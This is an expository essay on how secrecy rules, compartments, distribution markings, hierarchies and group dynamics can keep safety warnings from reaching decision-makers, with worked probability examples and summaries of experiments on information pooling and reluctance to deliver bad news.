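# How secrecy and distribution rules affect whether safety warnings reach decision-makers

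## What classification, compartments and distribution lists do to a warning

Governments, armed forces and companies limit who may see the dangerous or valuable knowledge they hold. Secrecy rules determine who may read a document, and distribution rules determine who receives it, by what route, and who may pass it on. These rules exist to keep knowledge away from people who would misuse it. They also apply to safety warnings, which are reports that something may cause serious harm, made while someone could still act on them.

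A warning is useful only if it reaches a decision-maker, meaning a person or body with authority to stop, change or permit the activity it concerns. Decision-makers often work in a different department, agency or firm from the group that found the danger, so rules meant to keep information from spies can also unintentionally keep it from decision-makers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides information that no one is trying to conceal.

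### The American system of classification

The United States is a convenient example because it publishes its secrecy rules. The basic text is *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed that December. The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, supervises the system. In August 2026, its director, Michael Thomas, still named the order as the source of the rules in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

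Under the order, an authorised official may classify information at one of three levels, depending on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. One category covers the vulnerabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure, which many safety warnings describe. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, must choose the lower one.

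A reader must then have a clearance, which is an agency's finding that they are eligible for access; a signed non-disclosure agreement; and a need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a determination that the person requires this specific information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore does not entitle someone to read any particular file. Need-to-know is awkward for warnings because someone has to judge the need before the person sees the report, and a person who has never heard of a danger cannot ask for the report on it.

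Compartments narrow access further by restricting a separately controlled body of information to people admitted by name. One legal form is the special access program. Unless the President authorises someone else, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create such a program, and only if a statute requires it or they find that the threat is exceptional and the ordinary rules are too weak. The number of people with access must stay reasonably small. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may limit the Oversight Office's access to its director, even though that office inspects them.

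Distribution markings are separate from classification levels and add further restrictions, according to *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. NOFORN keeps a document from foreigners. ORCON, short for "originator controlled", leaves control with the agency that wrote the document. An agency that receives a classified report without an ORCON marking may generally pass it to another agency whose staff meet the three conditions. If the report is marked ORCON, the agency must first get the originator's permission, under ODNI's 2012 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*. Recipients may share an ORCON report within their own organisation and with their headquarters without asking, but they need permission to send it to a decision-maker in a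 different department.

In an internal newsletter from April 2006, the National Security Agency credited a drive to avoid the ORCON marking with a 75 percent increase in the dissemination of counterterrorism reporting (The Intercept, *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels*, 2018). This suggests that the marking can hold back a lot of reporting, but the agency was describing its own initiative, and the figure counts reports sent, not reports read or acted on.

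The current US executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. The ban on classifying for these purposes dates back at least to the executive order of April 1982. But because the ban concerns motive, an official who can describe some real damage to national security may lawfully classify a report that also embarrasses the agency.

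Enforcement depends largely on insiders. People who hold the information and believe in good faith that its marking is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. They are protected from retribution and can appeal to an interagency panel, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. The backlog shows that the remedy is slow, but not how many warnings are stalled, because it also includes requests from the public for old records.

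Overclassification means marking information as more secret than its content justifies. It reduces the number of people who can read a document and adds no security. Senior officials admit that it happens. Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of War, wrote in a memo of 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg was arguing for a new automated tool, and the article does not include an estimate of how many documents are wrongly marked.

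### What companies use instead

Companies cannot classify information, but they can get much of the same effect through contracts and control of their computer systems. A project access list works like a compartment because staff who are not on it cannot open the project's files. Non-disclosure agreements bind employees, contractors and outside testers, who usually risk dismissal or a lawsuit if they break them. Firms also use physical security, in-house production instead of outsourcing, and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving, all of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists in *Information Hazards* (2011).

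Legal privilege can also block a warning. Its most familiar form protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A company can lose that protection by sharing the exchange, so an engineer's account of a fault written for the company's lawyers may stay with them.

Executive privilege, the President's qualified right to keep some communications from Congress, can now also limit what federal contractors tell Congress. On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which the National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* describes as an attempt to route congressional inquiries about contractors' government work through the White House. Contractors must report any such request, whether or not it seeks privileged material, and must follow instructions to withhold what the executive branch considers privileged. Penalties include termination of the contract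 and exclusion from future ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). Congress can still issue subpoenas, so a contractor told to withhold material may have to choose between risking contempt proceedings and risking its contract. The order's practical effect is unclear because guidance is still to come and commentators expect litigation.

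### The steps a warning must pass

Between the first suspicion and a decision lie seven steps, and failure at any one of them is enough to stop the warning.

| Step | Rules that bite here | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the danger | Need-to-know, compartments, project access lists | No warning forms, because no one person holds all the facts |
| That person writes it down | Markings carried over from sources; legal privilege | The text becomes as secret as its most secret source, or goes only to lawyers |
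| The author may send it | Originator control, non-disclosure agreements | Suppression or delay |
| The author knows whom to send it to | Distribution lists, closed membership of compartments | Arrival at the wrong desk |
| The recipient may read it | Clearance, need-to-know | Suppression, or delay while someone arranges access |
| The recipient understands it | Removal of secret content for a wider readership | Loss of detail |
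| The recipient can act | Originator's control over use | Delay, or knowledge without action |

A warning is suppressed when someone with authority refuses to release it or its author is afraid to try. The fear is reasonable, because under the American order even a negligent disclosure can bring a reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal or loss of access. On paper, an official who negligently classifies too much faces the same penalties. Whoever refuses to release an ORCON report must give written reasons, and the agency that asked for it can take the matter to the Director of National Intelligence.

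The rules themselves allow for some delay. A contractor's engineer with no authority to classify may write up a flaw and believe the text should be classified. The engineer must then protect it as if it were classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days under the order to decide. An agency that asks to forward an ORCON report should get an answer within three days or a justification for a longer wait, generally no more than seven days. ODNI allows 24 hours for time-critical requests. If lives are in imminent danger and an answer is needed in under eight hours, officials may use an emergency clause to tell people who have no clearance. Actual waiting times may be shorter or longer than these deadlines.

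Originator control can also restrict how a warning is used after delivery. Recipients of an ORCON report may not take investigative, operational or legal action on it without the originator's advance permission, and ODNI lists cybersecurity vulnerability assessments among the documents that may carry the marking. A security team could therefore have a valid warning about a system and fully understand it, but still need permission to act on it.

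A warning loses detail when someone rewrites it so that more people can read it. The usual device is the tear line, which the Director of Central Intelligence defined as the place in a secret report where a sanitised version begins. The sanitised text should keep the substance and omit what would identify the source. But readers often use the source to judge how seriously to take a claim, and a plant manager who learns only that an attack "may be possible" has little reason to shut down a plant. The emergency clause also limits detail, since officials who use it must disclose as little classified content as possible.

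The least dramatic failure is a warning that goes to the wrong person or office. The order requires agencies to update their routine distribution lists at least once a year, so a list can be many months out of date without anyone breaking a rule. A warning may go to an official who has changed jobs, or to an office that lost its authority in a reorganisation, and the records will still show that the agency sent it. ODNI tries to correct for this by requiring recipients of ORCON reports to request wider release when they know of someone else who needs the information, but this works only if recipients can recognise who that is.

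### The case for restriction

There are strong arguments for secrecy, and some apply most strongly to warnings. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A good warning often creates this risk, because the details that help a defender repair a weakness can also help an attacker exploit it. The more precise the warning is, the more useful it is to both.

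A warning can help an attacker even if its details stay secret. Attackers face a long search among countless ways of doing harm, and pointing to the promising ones can shorten that search, even when every fact is already public. Bostrom calls this risk an attention hazard. Defenders who concentrate their discussion on their worst vulnerabilities show an enemy where to attack. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough to help; the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world that an atomic bomb would work.

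A second reason for secrecy is to protect intelligence sources. A report may reveal how the danger was discovered, and an enemy who reads it can close that source, which would prevent later warnings. Foreign governments share what they know in confidence, and may stop if they see it circulating. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who warned that careless declassification can expose cyber exploits, endanger foreign relationships and get people killed. Companies must guard against theft as well as spying. A thorough safety report can reveal much of how a product works, and a rival that obtains the design doesn't have to pay for the research.

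Confidentiality can also help people speak up. Bostrom cites a study by Meade and Stasavage, which found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. The quality of debate also seemed to fall. A worried engineer may likewise say more in a confidential meeting than on the record.

Bostrom does not claim to know how common or serious such harms are compared with the benefits of openness. He also acknowledges that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to its value, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and that openness, at least in peacetime, makes a country militarily stronger.

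Most of the case for secrecy concerns who else might learn of the danger, so it gives no reason to keep the decision-maker ignorant. If the decision-maker is a single cleared official, a warning can in principle reach them and stay secret, and a failure points to bad routing or a bad judgement about who needed to know. The conflict is harder to avoid when many uncleared people must act, such as the operators of every hospital network in a country, because a warning that reaches all of them will probably reach an attacker too.

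### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method can show how often these rules stop a warning that mattered. Formal models can show that a given structure would lose warnings even if everyone in it were honest and competent, but only under the assumptions built into them. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher decides who holds which fact, but the participants are usually strangers with little at stake.

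Official inquiries provide the most direct evidence of what happened to real warnings, because investigators with legal powers can establish who knew what, and on which day. But these investigators are generally appointed after disasters, so they see few of the warnings that prevented one, and they read the files knowing which memo turned out to be right. Records from systems in use, such as counts of reports filed or forwarded, cover the ordinary cases that inquiries miss, but they rarely show whether anyone acted.

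Written rules set out what people may and must do, but what people actually do can be very different. Researchers can compare the two when documents let them follow a single warning from desk to desk, though much of the record comes from organisations with an interest in how the story is told. The hardest warnings to study are those that never formed because the facts were split between two compartments and nobody had access to both. Nobody wrote these warnings down, so they usually come to light only if the harm occurs and someone later compares the two files.

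## Models of how warnings are lost in hierarchies and compartments

Economists who studied bureaucracy in the 1960s attributed lost messages mainly to the length of the chain they travel along. Sociologists who studied accidents from the 1970s onward paid more attention to how an organisation divides its knowledge. On either account, an organisation with no secrets would still lose some warnings, and classification and compartments add to that loss.

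### Loss at each level of a hierarchy

The economist Gordon Tullock compared communication in a bureaucracy to whispering a message down a line of people, and argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people and the complexity of the message, according to *Inside Leviathan*, an Econlib essay on his work. Complexity matters for safety because warnings often contain conditions, so "the valve may stick if the pressure drops quickly" can easily become "the valve may stick" or "the valve is probably fine".

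Oliver Williamson modelled loss across levels of a hierarchy in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In his model, α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. An instruction crosses n − 1 boundaries in an organisation with n levels, so if α is the same at each boundary, αⁿ⁻¹ survives. With α at 0.9, 81 percent survives in an organisation with three levels and 73 percent in one with four. Williamson assumed that nobody further along the chain restores what someone earlier dropped. He wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Applying the model to warnings extends it, because α measures work that serves a superior's aims, though he also argued that information loses quality on its way up.

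Removing levels reduces this loss but gives each manager more people to supervise. If each manager supervises ten people, a hundred workers need three levels, counting the workers and the person at the top. If each manager supervises five, they need four. The flatter organisation has fewer boundaries, but each manager has less time for each subordinate and may miss more of what they report, so it can lose either fewer or more warnings overall.

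In Tullock's whispering game and Williamson's algebra, information is lost even if everyone is honest. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumed instead that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. Some want power, income and prestige, others want security and convenience, and all depend on their superiors for promotion. Downs concluded that officials inevitably distort what they pass upward, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The economist Albert Breton likewise argued that officials withhold or alter information so that their superiors will think well of them. Downs left out the arguments for his hypotheses to meet a word limit, so his paper offers predictions to test without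 proving them.

Information can also be lost without any self-interest, because even a conscientious summary leaves something out. Downs wrote, in a passage quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, that if each official condenses a report before passing it on, the final version will differ greatly in quality from the original.

If warnings are lost through simple copying error, good and bad news should get through about equally well, and a shorter chain should help both. If they are lost through self-interest, bad news should get through less well than good news, especially when it reflects badly on the person passing it on. Cutting levels would then help less than changing who gets the blame.

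Real reporting chains can be long. Light (2017), in *People on People on People*, found that in 2002 nurses in American veterans' hospitals reported upward through nine formal layers, and air traffic controllers through twelve. When he included informal gatekeepers such as chiefs of staff, both groups had nineteen layers. Light counted posts but did not trace messages, and some warnings may skip several layers.

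A simple calculation shows how losses accumulate. Once someone has noticed a danger, six of the seven steps between suspicion and decision remain. If each step passes the warning on 90 percent of the time, a figure assumed for illustration, and the result at one step has no bearing on the result at another, the chance that the warning passes all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Adding a second route of six such steps, independent of the first, raises the chance that the warning arrives to 1 − (1 − 0.53)², or about 78 percent, because the warning is lost only if both routes fail. The table extends the same assumptions to chains as long as the ones Light counted.

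| Gates on each route | Chance of arrival by one route | Chance of arrival with two independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 78% |
| 9 | 39% | 62% |
| 12 | 28% | 49% |
| 19 | 14% | 25% |

Downs also wrote that top officials need redundant channels and ways around the middle levels, even though these look inefficient, to check how much the official channel distorts information. If two reports disagree, the reader can tell that something is wrong, even if neither report is complete.

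### Facts in separate hands

A better route for warnings does not help if nobody knows enough to write one. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied this problem by reading public inquiry reports, first on three disasters for a 1976 article and then on many more for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes the sequence he found in disasters. At the start, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions that fit them. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people overlook or misunderstand them. A precipitating event then exposes the hidden problems, and the disaster follows immediately. Rescue comes next, and people finally revise their beliefs.

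*Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes Turner's analysis of 84 British government accident reports published over eleven years. People missed warning events because they held wrong assumptions, struggled to handle information in complex situations, or were reluctant to fear the worst. They also overlooked breaches of precautions when the regulations were unclear. Often the information existed but was buried in masses of irrelevant material, arrived only at the moment of crisis, or went to someone who could not piece it together.

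Turner used the term "variable disjunction of information" for a situation in which the parties dealing with a problem cannot all obtain the same information about it, and so interpret it differently. According to Management-Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, he expected to find this where a problem has vague goals and no established routine for solving it. Compartments and need-to-know rules deliberately create this situation, which arises by accident in ordinary organisations.

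Commercial firms can have the same difficulty even without compartments. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* cites the recall of millions of Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers, where nobody had all the information needed to see the whole situation.

Turner relied on inquiries into disasters, and the sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that these leave out similar systems that did not fail. The inquiries therefore show that facts were often scattered before a disaster, but not how often scattered facts lead to one.

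In a second illustration, a warning depends on two facts held in separate compartments, and an agency has 20 analysts. Each analyst has access to each fact with probability p, independently of the other fact and of the other analysts. A given analyst has access to both facts with probability p², so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (1 − p²)²⁰. This chance is about 18 percent when p is 0.1 and about 85 percent when p is 0.3.

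When p is 0.1, each fact has two readers on average, so neither compartment looks neglected. Yet about four times in five, no analyst sees both facts. Because the formula squares p, tripling it makes each analyst nine times as likely to see both. If the warning depends on three facts, the chance that at least one analyst sees them all falls to about 2 percent when p is 0.1 and 42 percent when p is 0.3.

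The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. Senior staff may hold many clearances at once, which makes it more likely that someone sees both facts. A strict need-to-know rule makes this less likely, because an analyst who works on one subject will usually have no reason to see the other. Even an analyst who has seen both facts may not realise that they belong together.

### Structural secrecy

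Vaughan developed her idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle accident. She traced this secrecy to an organisation's division of labour, hierarchy, paperwork and relations with its regulators. Specialists each learn their own part of a problem in their own vocabulary, so someone in another department may read a report and miss what is alarming about it. Senior managers rely on summaries because they cannot read everything. Regulators depend on the organisation for much of their information and miss the same things it does.

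Sending more documents may not help, since each one also takes up some of the reader's limited time. Unlike a simple model of gates, in which a warning either arrives or does not, Vaughan's account allows for a complete report that arrives on time but does not inform its reader.

Downs would look for an official who softened the report to protect their career, whereas on Vaughan's account everyone may have sent what the rules required. Punishing individuals would then do little good, because their replacements would work within the same structure.

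Her account also makes it harder to blame classification when a secret programme loses a warning, because the warning might have been lost anyway through the programme's hierarchy and specialisation. To show that secrecy was responsible, an investigator needs evidence that a particular restriction stopped a particular person from seeing or sending information.

The concept of structural secrecy has the drawback of being broad. Every large organisation divides its labour and summarises its reports, and most do not have a disaster in any given year. The concept explains why warnings in general are vulnerable, but it is much less help in predicting which ones an organisation will lose.

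### More readers and more leaks

Giving more people access could help them connect facts that compartments keep apart, but it also raises the chance of a leak. As a third illustration, suppose each reader leaks with probability 1 percent, independently of the others. With 20 readers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, and with 100 readers it is about 63 percent. The 1 percent is again an assumed figure, and a real one would depend on the period, the material and the people.

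The next table applies this leak rate to the example of the 20 analysts. It counts anyone who sees at least one of the two facts as a reader and gives each reader a 1 percent chance of leaking. The last row adds a twenty-first analyst, whom the agency deliberately admits to both compartments.

| Chance that an analyst has access to each fact | Average number of readers | Chance that someone sees both facts | Chance of a leak |
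|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 56% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 10.2 | 85% | 10% |
| 0.1, plus one analyst admitted to both | 4.8 | 100% | 5% |

Raising access from 0.1 to 0.3 adds about 67 percentage points to the chance that someone sees both facts and about 6 points to the chance of a leak. If someone who sees both facts always raises the alarm in time, wider access is worthwhile unless a leak would do more than about eleven times the harm the warning would prevent.

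That comparison assumes there is a warning to find, and most pairs of secrets do not contain one. If only one pair in a hundred does, the agency risks a leak on all hundred pairs but benefits from only one. Wider access is then worthwhile only if a leak would do less than about a ninth of the harm that the warning would prevent. Two agencies facing the same probabilities could therefore reasonably choose different rules if one holds old maintenance records and the other holds weapon designs.

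### What happens when the assumptions fail

Gates in the same organisation are rarely independent. The people who operate them tend to share beliefs, bosses and deadlines, so a warning that one of them dislikes will probably meet resistance from the next. Suppose half of all warnings are routine and pass each gate 98 percent of the time, while the other half are unwelcome and pass 82 percent of the time. The average is still 90 percent. One route of six gates delivers 59 percent of all warnings, up from the original 53 percent, but only 30 percent of the unwelcome ones. A second route raises the overall figure to 75 percent and the figure for unwelcome warnings to 52 percent. Correlation therefore raises the overall figure for a single route, even though fewer unwelcome warnings get through, and reduces the benefit of adding a second route.

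Routes that look separate can also lead to the same decision-makers. Choo describes three requests for images of the space shuttle Columbia after foam struck its wing during launch in 2003. Different people sent the requests to three different managers, but the Mission Management Team cancelled them all. It did so partly because they had not come through the "proper channels", and partly because its members doubted that foam could seriously threaten the shuttle and worried about delay. A fourth request would probably have met the same objections.

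Shared interests can also connect two routes. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) analyses whom a decision-maker should consult, and in what order, when the people with the information may collude. In its model, the only minimal arrangement that is both efficient and resistant to collusion is for the decision-maker to hear people with opposing interests one after the other, in each other's presence. The first speaker's report determines how much the second must prove. A director might, for example, hear the safety office and the production office in the same room. Compartments make this difficult, because each speaker needs clearance for the other's evidence.

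Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, asks whether redundant agencies are wasteful or a hedge against political uncertainty. One reason to suspect waste is that a second channel may weaken the first, because people who know about another channel may leave the warning to it. In the six-gate example, if this lowers each gate's pass rate from 90 to about 82.5 percent, two routes together are no more likely to deliver the warning than the original one was alone.

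Gates also help by stopping false alarms. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work *Communication In Organizations* discusses, compared hierarchies with polyarchies, in which several people can each make decisions. When every level must approve a proposal, an organisation accepts fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones. The same is true of warnings. Suppose each gate passes 90 percent of true warnings and 50 percent of false ones, and people raise 100 false warnings for every true one. After six gates, about three false warnings arrive for each true one. With two such routes, about four do. With no gates, the decision-maker receives 100 false warnings for each true one.

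Wide distribution creates a similar problem for analysts, which Roberta Wohlstetter described in her study of Pearl Harbor as the difficulty of picking out signals from noise. In the example of the 20 analysts, raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the average amount of material each analyst is allowed to read. If they have time for only a third of it and choose at random, each analyst's chance of reading a given fact falls back to 0.1. The chance that someone reads both facts returns to 18 percent, but the leak risk stays at 10 percent, because people can copy a file without reading it.

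For this reason, the choice of reader can matter more than the number of readers. In the table, admitting one well-placed analyst to both compartments does more to bring the facts together than tripling everyone's access, and it raises the risk of a leak by about 1 percentage point instead of 6. The same applies to preventing leaks. If one person in a group of 100 is a spy, cutting the list to 20 people at random leaves a 20 percent chance that the spy is on it, whereas identifying and removing the spy eliminates the risk and leaves 99 readers.

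Choosing the right reader is hard because someone has to know in advance which compartments belong together. An agency with 50 compartments has 1,225 possible pairs. It could admit one person to all 50, but that person would have far too much to read, and a foreign service that recruited them would obtain everything. The agency could also ask the head of each compartment to nominate related ones, but the heads know little about what other compartments contain.

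## Laboratory experiments on divided information, bad news and secrecy

An agency that will not give one person access to every compartment could instead have the heads of several compartments meet, clear them to speak freely, and leave them to work out the warning together. Psychologists have tested groups in much the same position since the 1980s, and most of those groups fail to piece the information together. Other experiments cover reluctance to deliver bad news, limits on who may write to whom, and how a "secret" label affects a reader's judgement.

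### Groups that hold all the facts but do not combine them

In a hidden profile, a group's combined facts favour one choice, while the facts each member holds favour another. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with eleven equally convincing facts, an example that is easy to adapt to a safety warning. Suppose three managers must decide whether to shut down a plant, with seven reasons to shut it down (S1 to S7) and four to keep it running (R1 to R4).

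| Manager | Reasons to shut down | Reasons to keep running | Favours before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | S1, S2, S3 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | Running |
| Y | S1, S4, S5 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | Running |
| Z | S1, S6, S7 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | Running |
| All three together | Seven | Four | Shutting down |

To change sides, a manager must hear at least two of the four reasons that only the other managers know. If each manager mentions each reason they know with probability 0.3, a figure assumed for illustration, the chance of hearing at least two is about 35 percent. It falls to about 11 percent if managers who favour running mention reasons for a shutdown half as often. The reasons to keep running have an advantage because any of the three managers can raise them, which gives each reason a 66 percent chance of coming up at the same 0.3 probability.

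Stasser and Titus tested the idea on 228 psychology students, who met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the group together had his complete profile. Candidate A won in 83 percent of the 18 fully informed groups and 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information, even though the researchers had told participants that other members might have information they lacked.

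Discussion often made the error worse. When the researchers divided the facts to favour candidate B, 61 percent of students preferred him before the discussion and 75 percent afterwards. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read beforehand, but no more of his bad ones.

In the 25 groups that began split three to one, the lone member's candidate never won. Early disagreement between supporters of B and C did not bring out the hidden facts about A, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information happened to include at least two members who favoured him from the start. A worried engineer may therefore do better to find an ally before the meeting, though seven groups are too few to be sure.

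The basic result held up in a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts everyone already had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

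Whether group members know each other also affects how well they use divided information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a set of clues and asked them to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each person held unique clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew while strangers only added up their opinions. Strict compartments keep apart the people who would need to know each other to pool information this way.

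In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared ordinary discussion with a procedure in which members act as advocates for the options. The advocacy groups discussed more information, both shared and unshared.

Distribution rules can therefore give people access to information without ensuring that they share what they know. If a warning depends on two facts and no analyst has access to both, putting the people who hold them on the same list or in the same meeting gives them a chance to combine the facts, but they will probably spend the time discussing what they both already know. A chair could ask each person in turn for something the others have not seen, before anyone states a preference.

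### Reluctance to deliver bad news

Someone who holds the whole warning may still hesitate to pass it on. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", after work by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, their 1970 experiment tried to remove the ordinary reasons for silence, such as a history with the recipient or an expected reward or punishment. Participants had either good or bad news for a man called Glen, and they were less willing to pass on the bad news. Vaswani (2014), a student summarizing the study, adds that all but one participant delivered the news once Glen prompted them. If people at work behave the same way, a decision-maker can get some warnings by asking for them.

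Rosen and Tesser's participants hesitated to pass on bad news even though, unlike the officials Downs wrote about, they had no promotion at stake. Protecting staff from retaliation may therefore not be enough to make them speak up.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Safety warnings are important by definition, so the exception for trivial messages does not cover them.

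Later experiments have reproduced the finding but support different explanations for it. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) reports an experiment with 165 pairs of women, in which one gave the other good or bad news. Response times showed the usual hesitation over bad news, among friends and strangers alike. The results fitted concern for one's own image better than concern for the listener. An experiment with 309 people, described in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, suggested instead that people hesitate because they privately fear distressing the recipient. Hesitation was about the same whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text message or by email.

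The best design for a reporting channel depends on why people stay silent. If they want to protect their image, an anonymous channel should help. If they don't want to upset the recipient, it would be better to send the warning to someone it doesn't hurt, such as a safety office with no stake in the project. The finding about text and email suggests that moving the conversation onto a screen may not be enough. But these experiments measured hesitation within a single conversation, so they may be weak evidence about a memo that an engineer delays for weeks.

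### Who may write to whom

In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, his thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harold Leavitt (1949) tested how limits on direct messages between members affect a group's work. He built on a mathematical description of groups by his adviser, Alex Bavelas, and the thesis became the basis of a well-known 1951 article. Leavitt put 100 undergraduates into 20 groups of five. Each person had a card with five symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. Everyone in the group had to find the shared symbol by passing written notes through slots in a partitioned table.

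Leavitt created four patterns by opening and blocking slots. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link removed, and the Y was a chain with a fork at one end. In the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth at the centre. Any of these groups could in theory solve the problem with eight notes, four to collect the information in one place and four to send the answer back. A group of *n* people needs at least 2(*n* − 1) notes. Five groups worked in each pattern for fifteen rounds, and the table gives their averages.

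| Pattern | Fastest correct round, in seconds | Fewest notes in a correct round | Errors in 15 rounds | Errors never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50.4 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| Chain | 53.2 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Y | 35.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Wheel | 32.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

At their best, the wheel groups were clearly faster than the circle groups and needed fewer than half as many notes. However, Leavitt did not think he had properly tested speed in general, because times varied widely and groups spent much of each round writing and passing notes.

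One group made 34 of the wheel's 49 errors, so the total is misleading. Leavitt described a wheel group whose central member mistook incoming information for answers and sent it back out as the solution, though the group recovered after a few rounds. If a central office that collects every safety report misreads one, it likewise passes the mistake on to everyone who depends on it. The circle groups made the most errors but corrected 61 percent of them, compared with about 37 percent in the chain.

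People at the edge of a pattern were also the least satisfied with their jobs. This could matter for a reporting system that relies on junior staff to keep sending information to people at the centre who rarely tell them what happened to it.

Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, followed up these experiments by separating the work of getting organised from the work of solving the problem. They attributed much of the difference between communication patterns to how hard it was for a group to organise itself. An awkward distribution rule may therefore do less damage among people who have had time to find a way of working with it, and more in an emergency that brings together offices with no shared routine.

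Leavitt's task favoured central control because it was simple. Every participant knew that all five cards mattered and what to look for on them. With a real warning, the person at the edge of the network may not know that they hold an important fact, and the person at the centre may not recognise it when it arrives.

### Secret labels and the weight readers give them

Marking a warning secret can affect how much weight a reader gives it relative to other information. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In their first experiment, participants read favourable and unfavourable information about foreign political candidates and decided whether to recommend them. Some were told that the unfavourable information was secret and the favourable information public, and others were told the reverse. On a five-point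 scale, the average recommendation was 2.53 when the unfavourable information was secret and 3.01 when the favourable information was. Both groups read the same facts, so the labels alone moved the average by about half a point.

The other two experiments used government documents. In one, which the researchers described in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, participants read two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should act to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports that participants rated each paper more highly, relative to the other, when they believed it was secret. People also tended to think a decision was wiser when it was based on information labelled secret.

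A government may restrict a report because it came from a well-placed source, so a reader who knows nothing else about the report could sensibly treat its secrecy marking as weak evidence of quality. But officials also classify documents for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as protecting a negotiation, and overclassification makes the marking even less informative.

An invented example shows how a secret report can make a reader's estimate worse. Two independent reports estimate the pressure at which a tank will fail. The open report has a typical error of 10 units and the secret one 20. The best combination gives the open report 80 percent of the weight and has a typical error of about 9. A reader who instead gives the secret report 80 percent has an error of about 16, and one who weights the reports equally has an error of about 11. Both would have a smaller error if they used only the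 open report.

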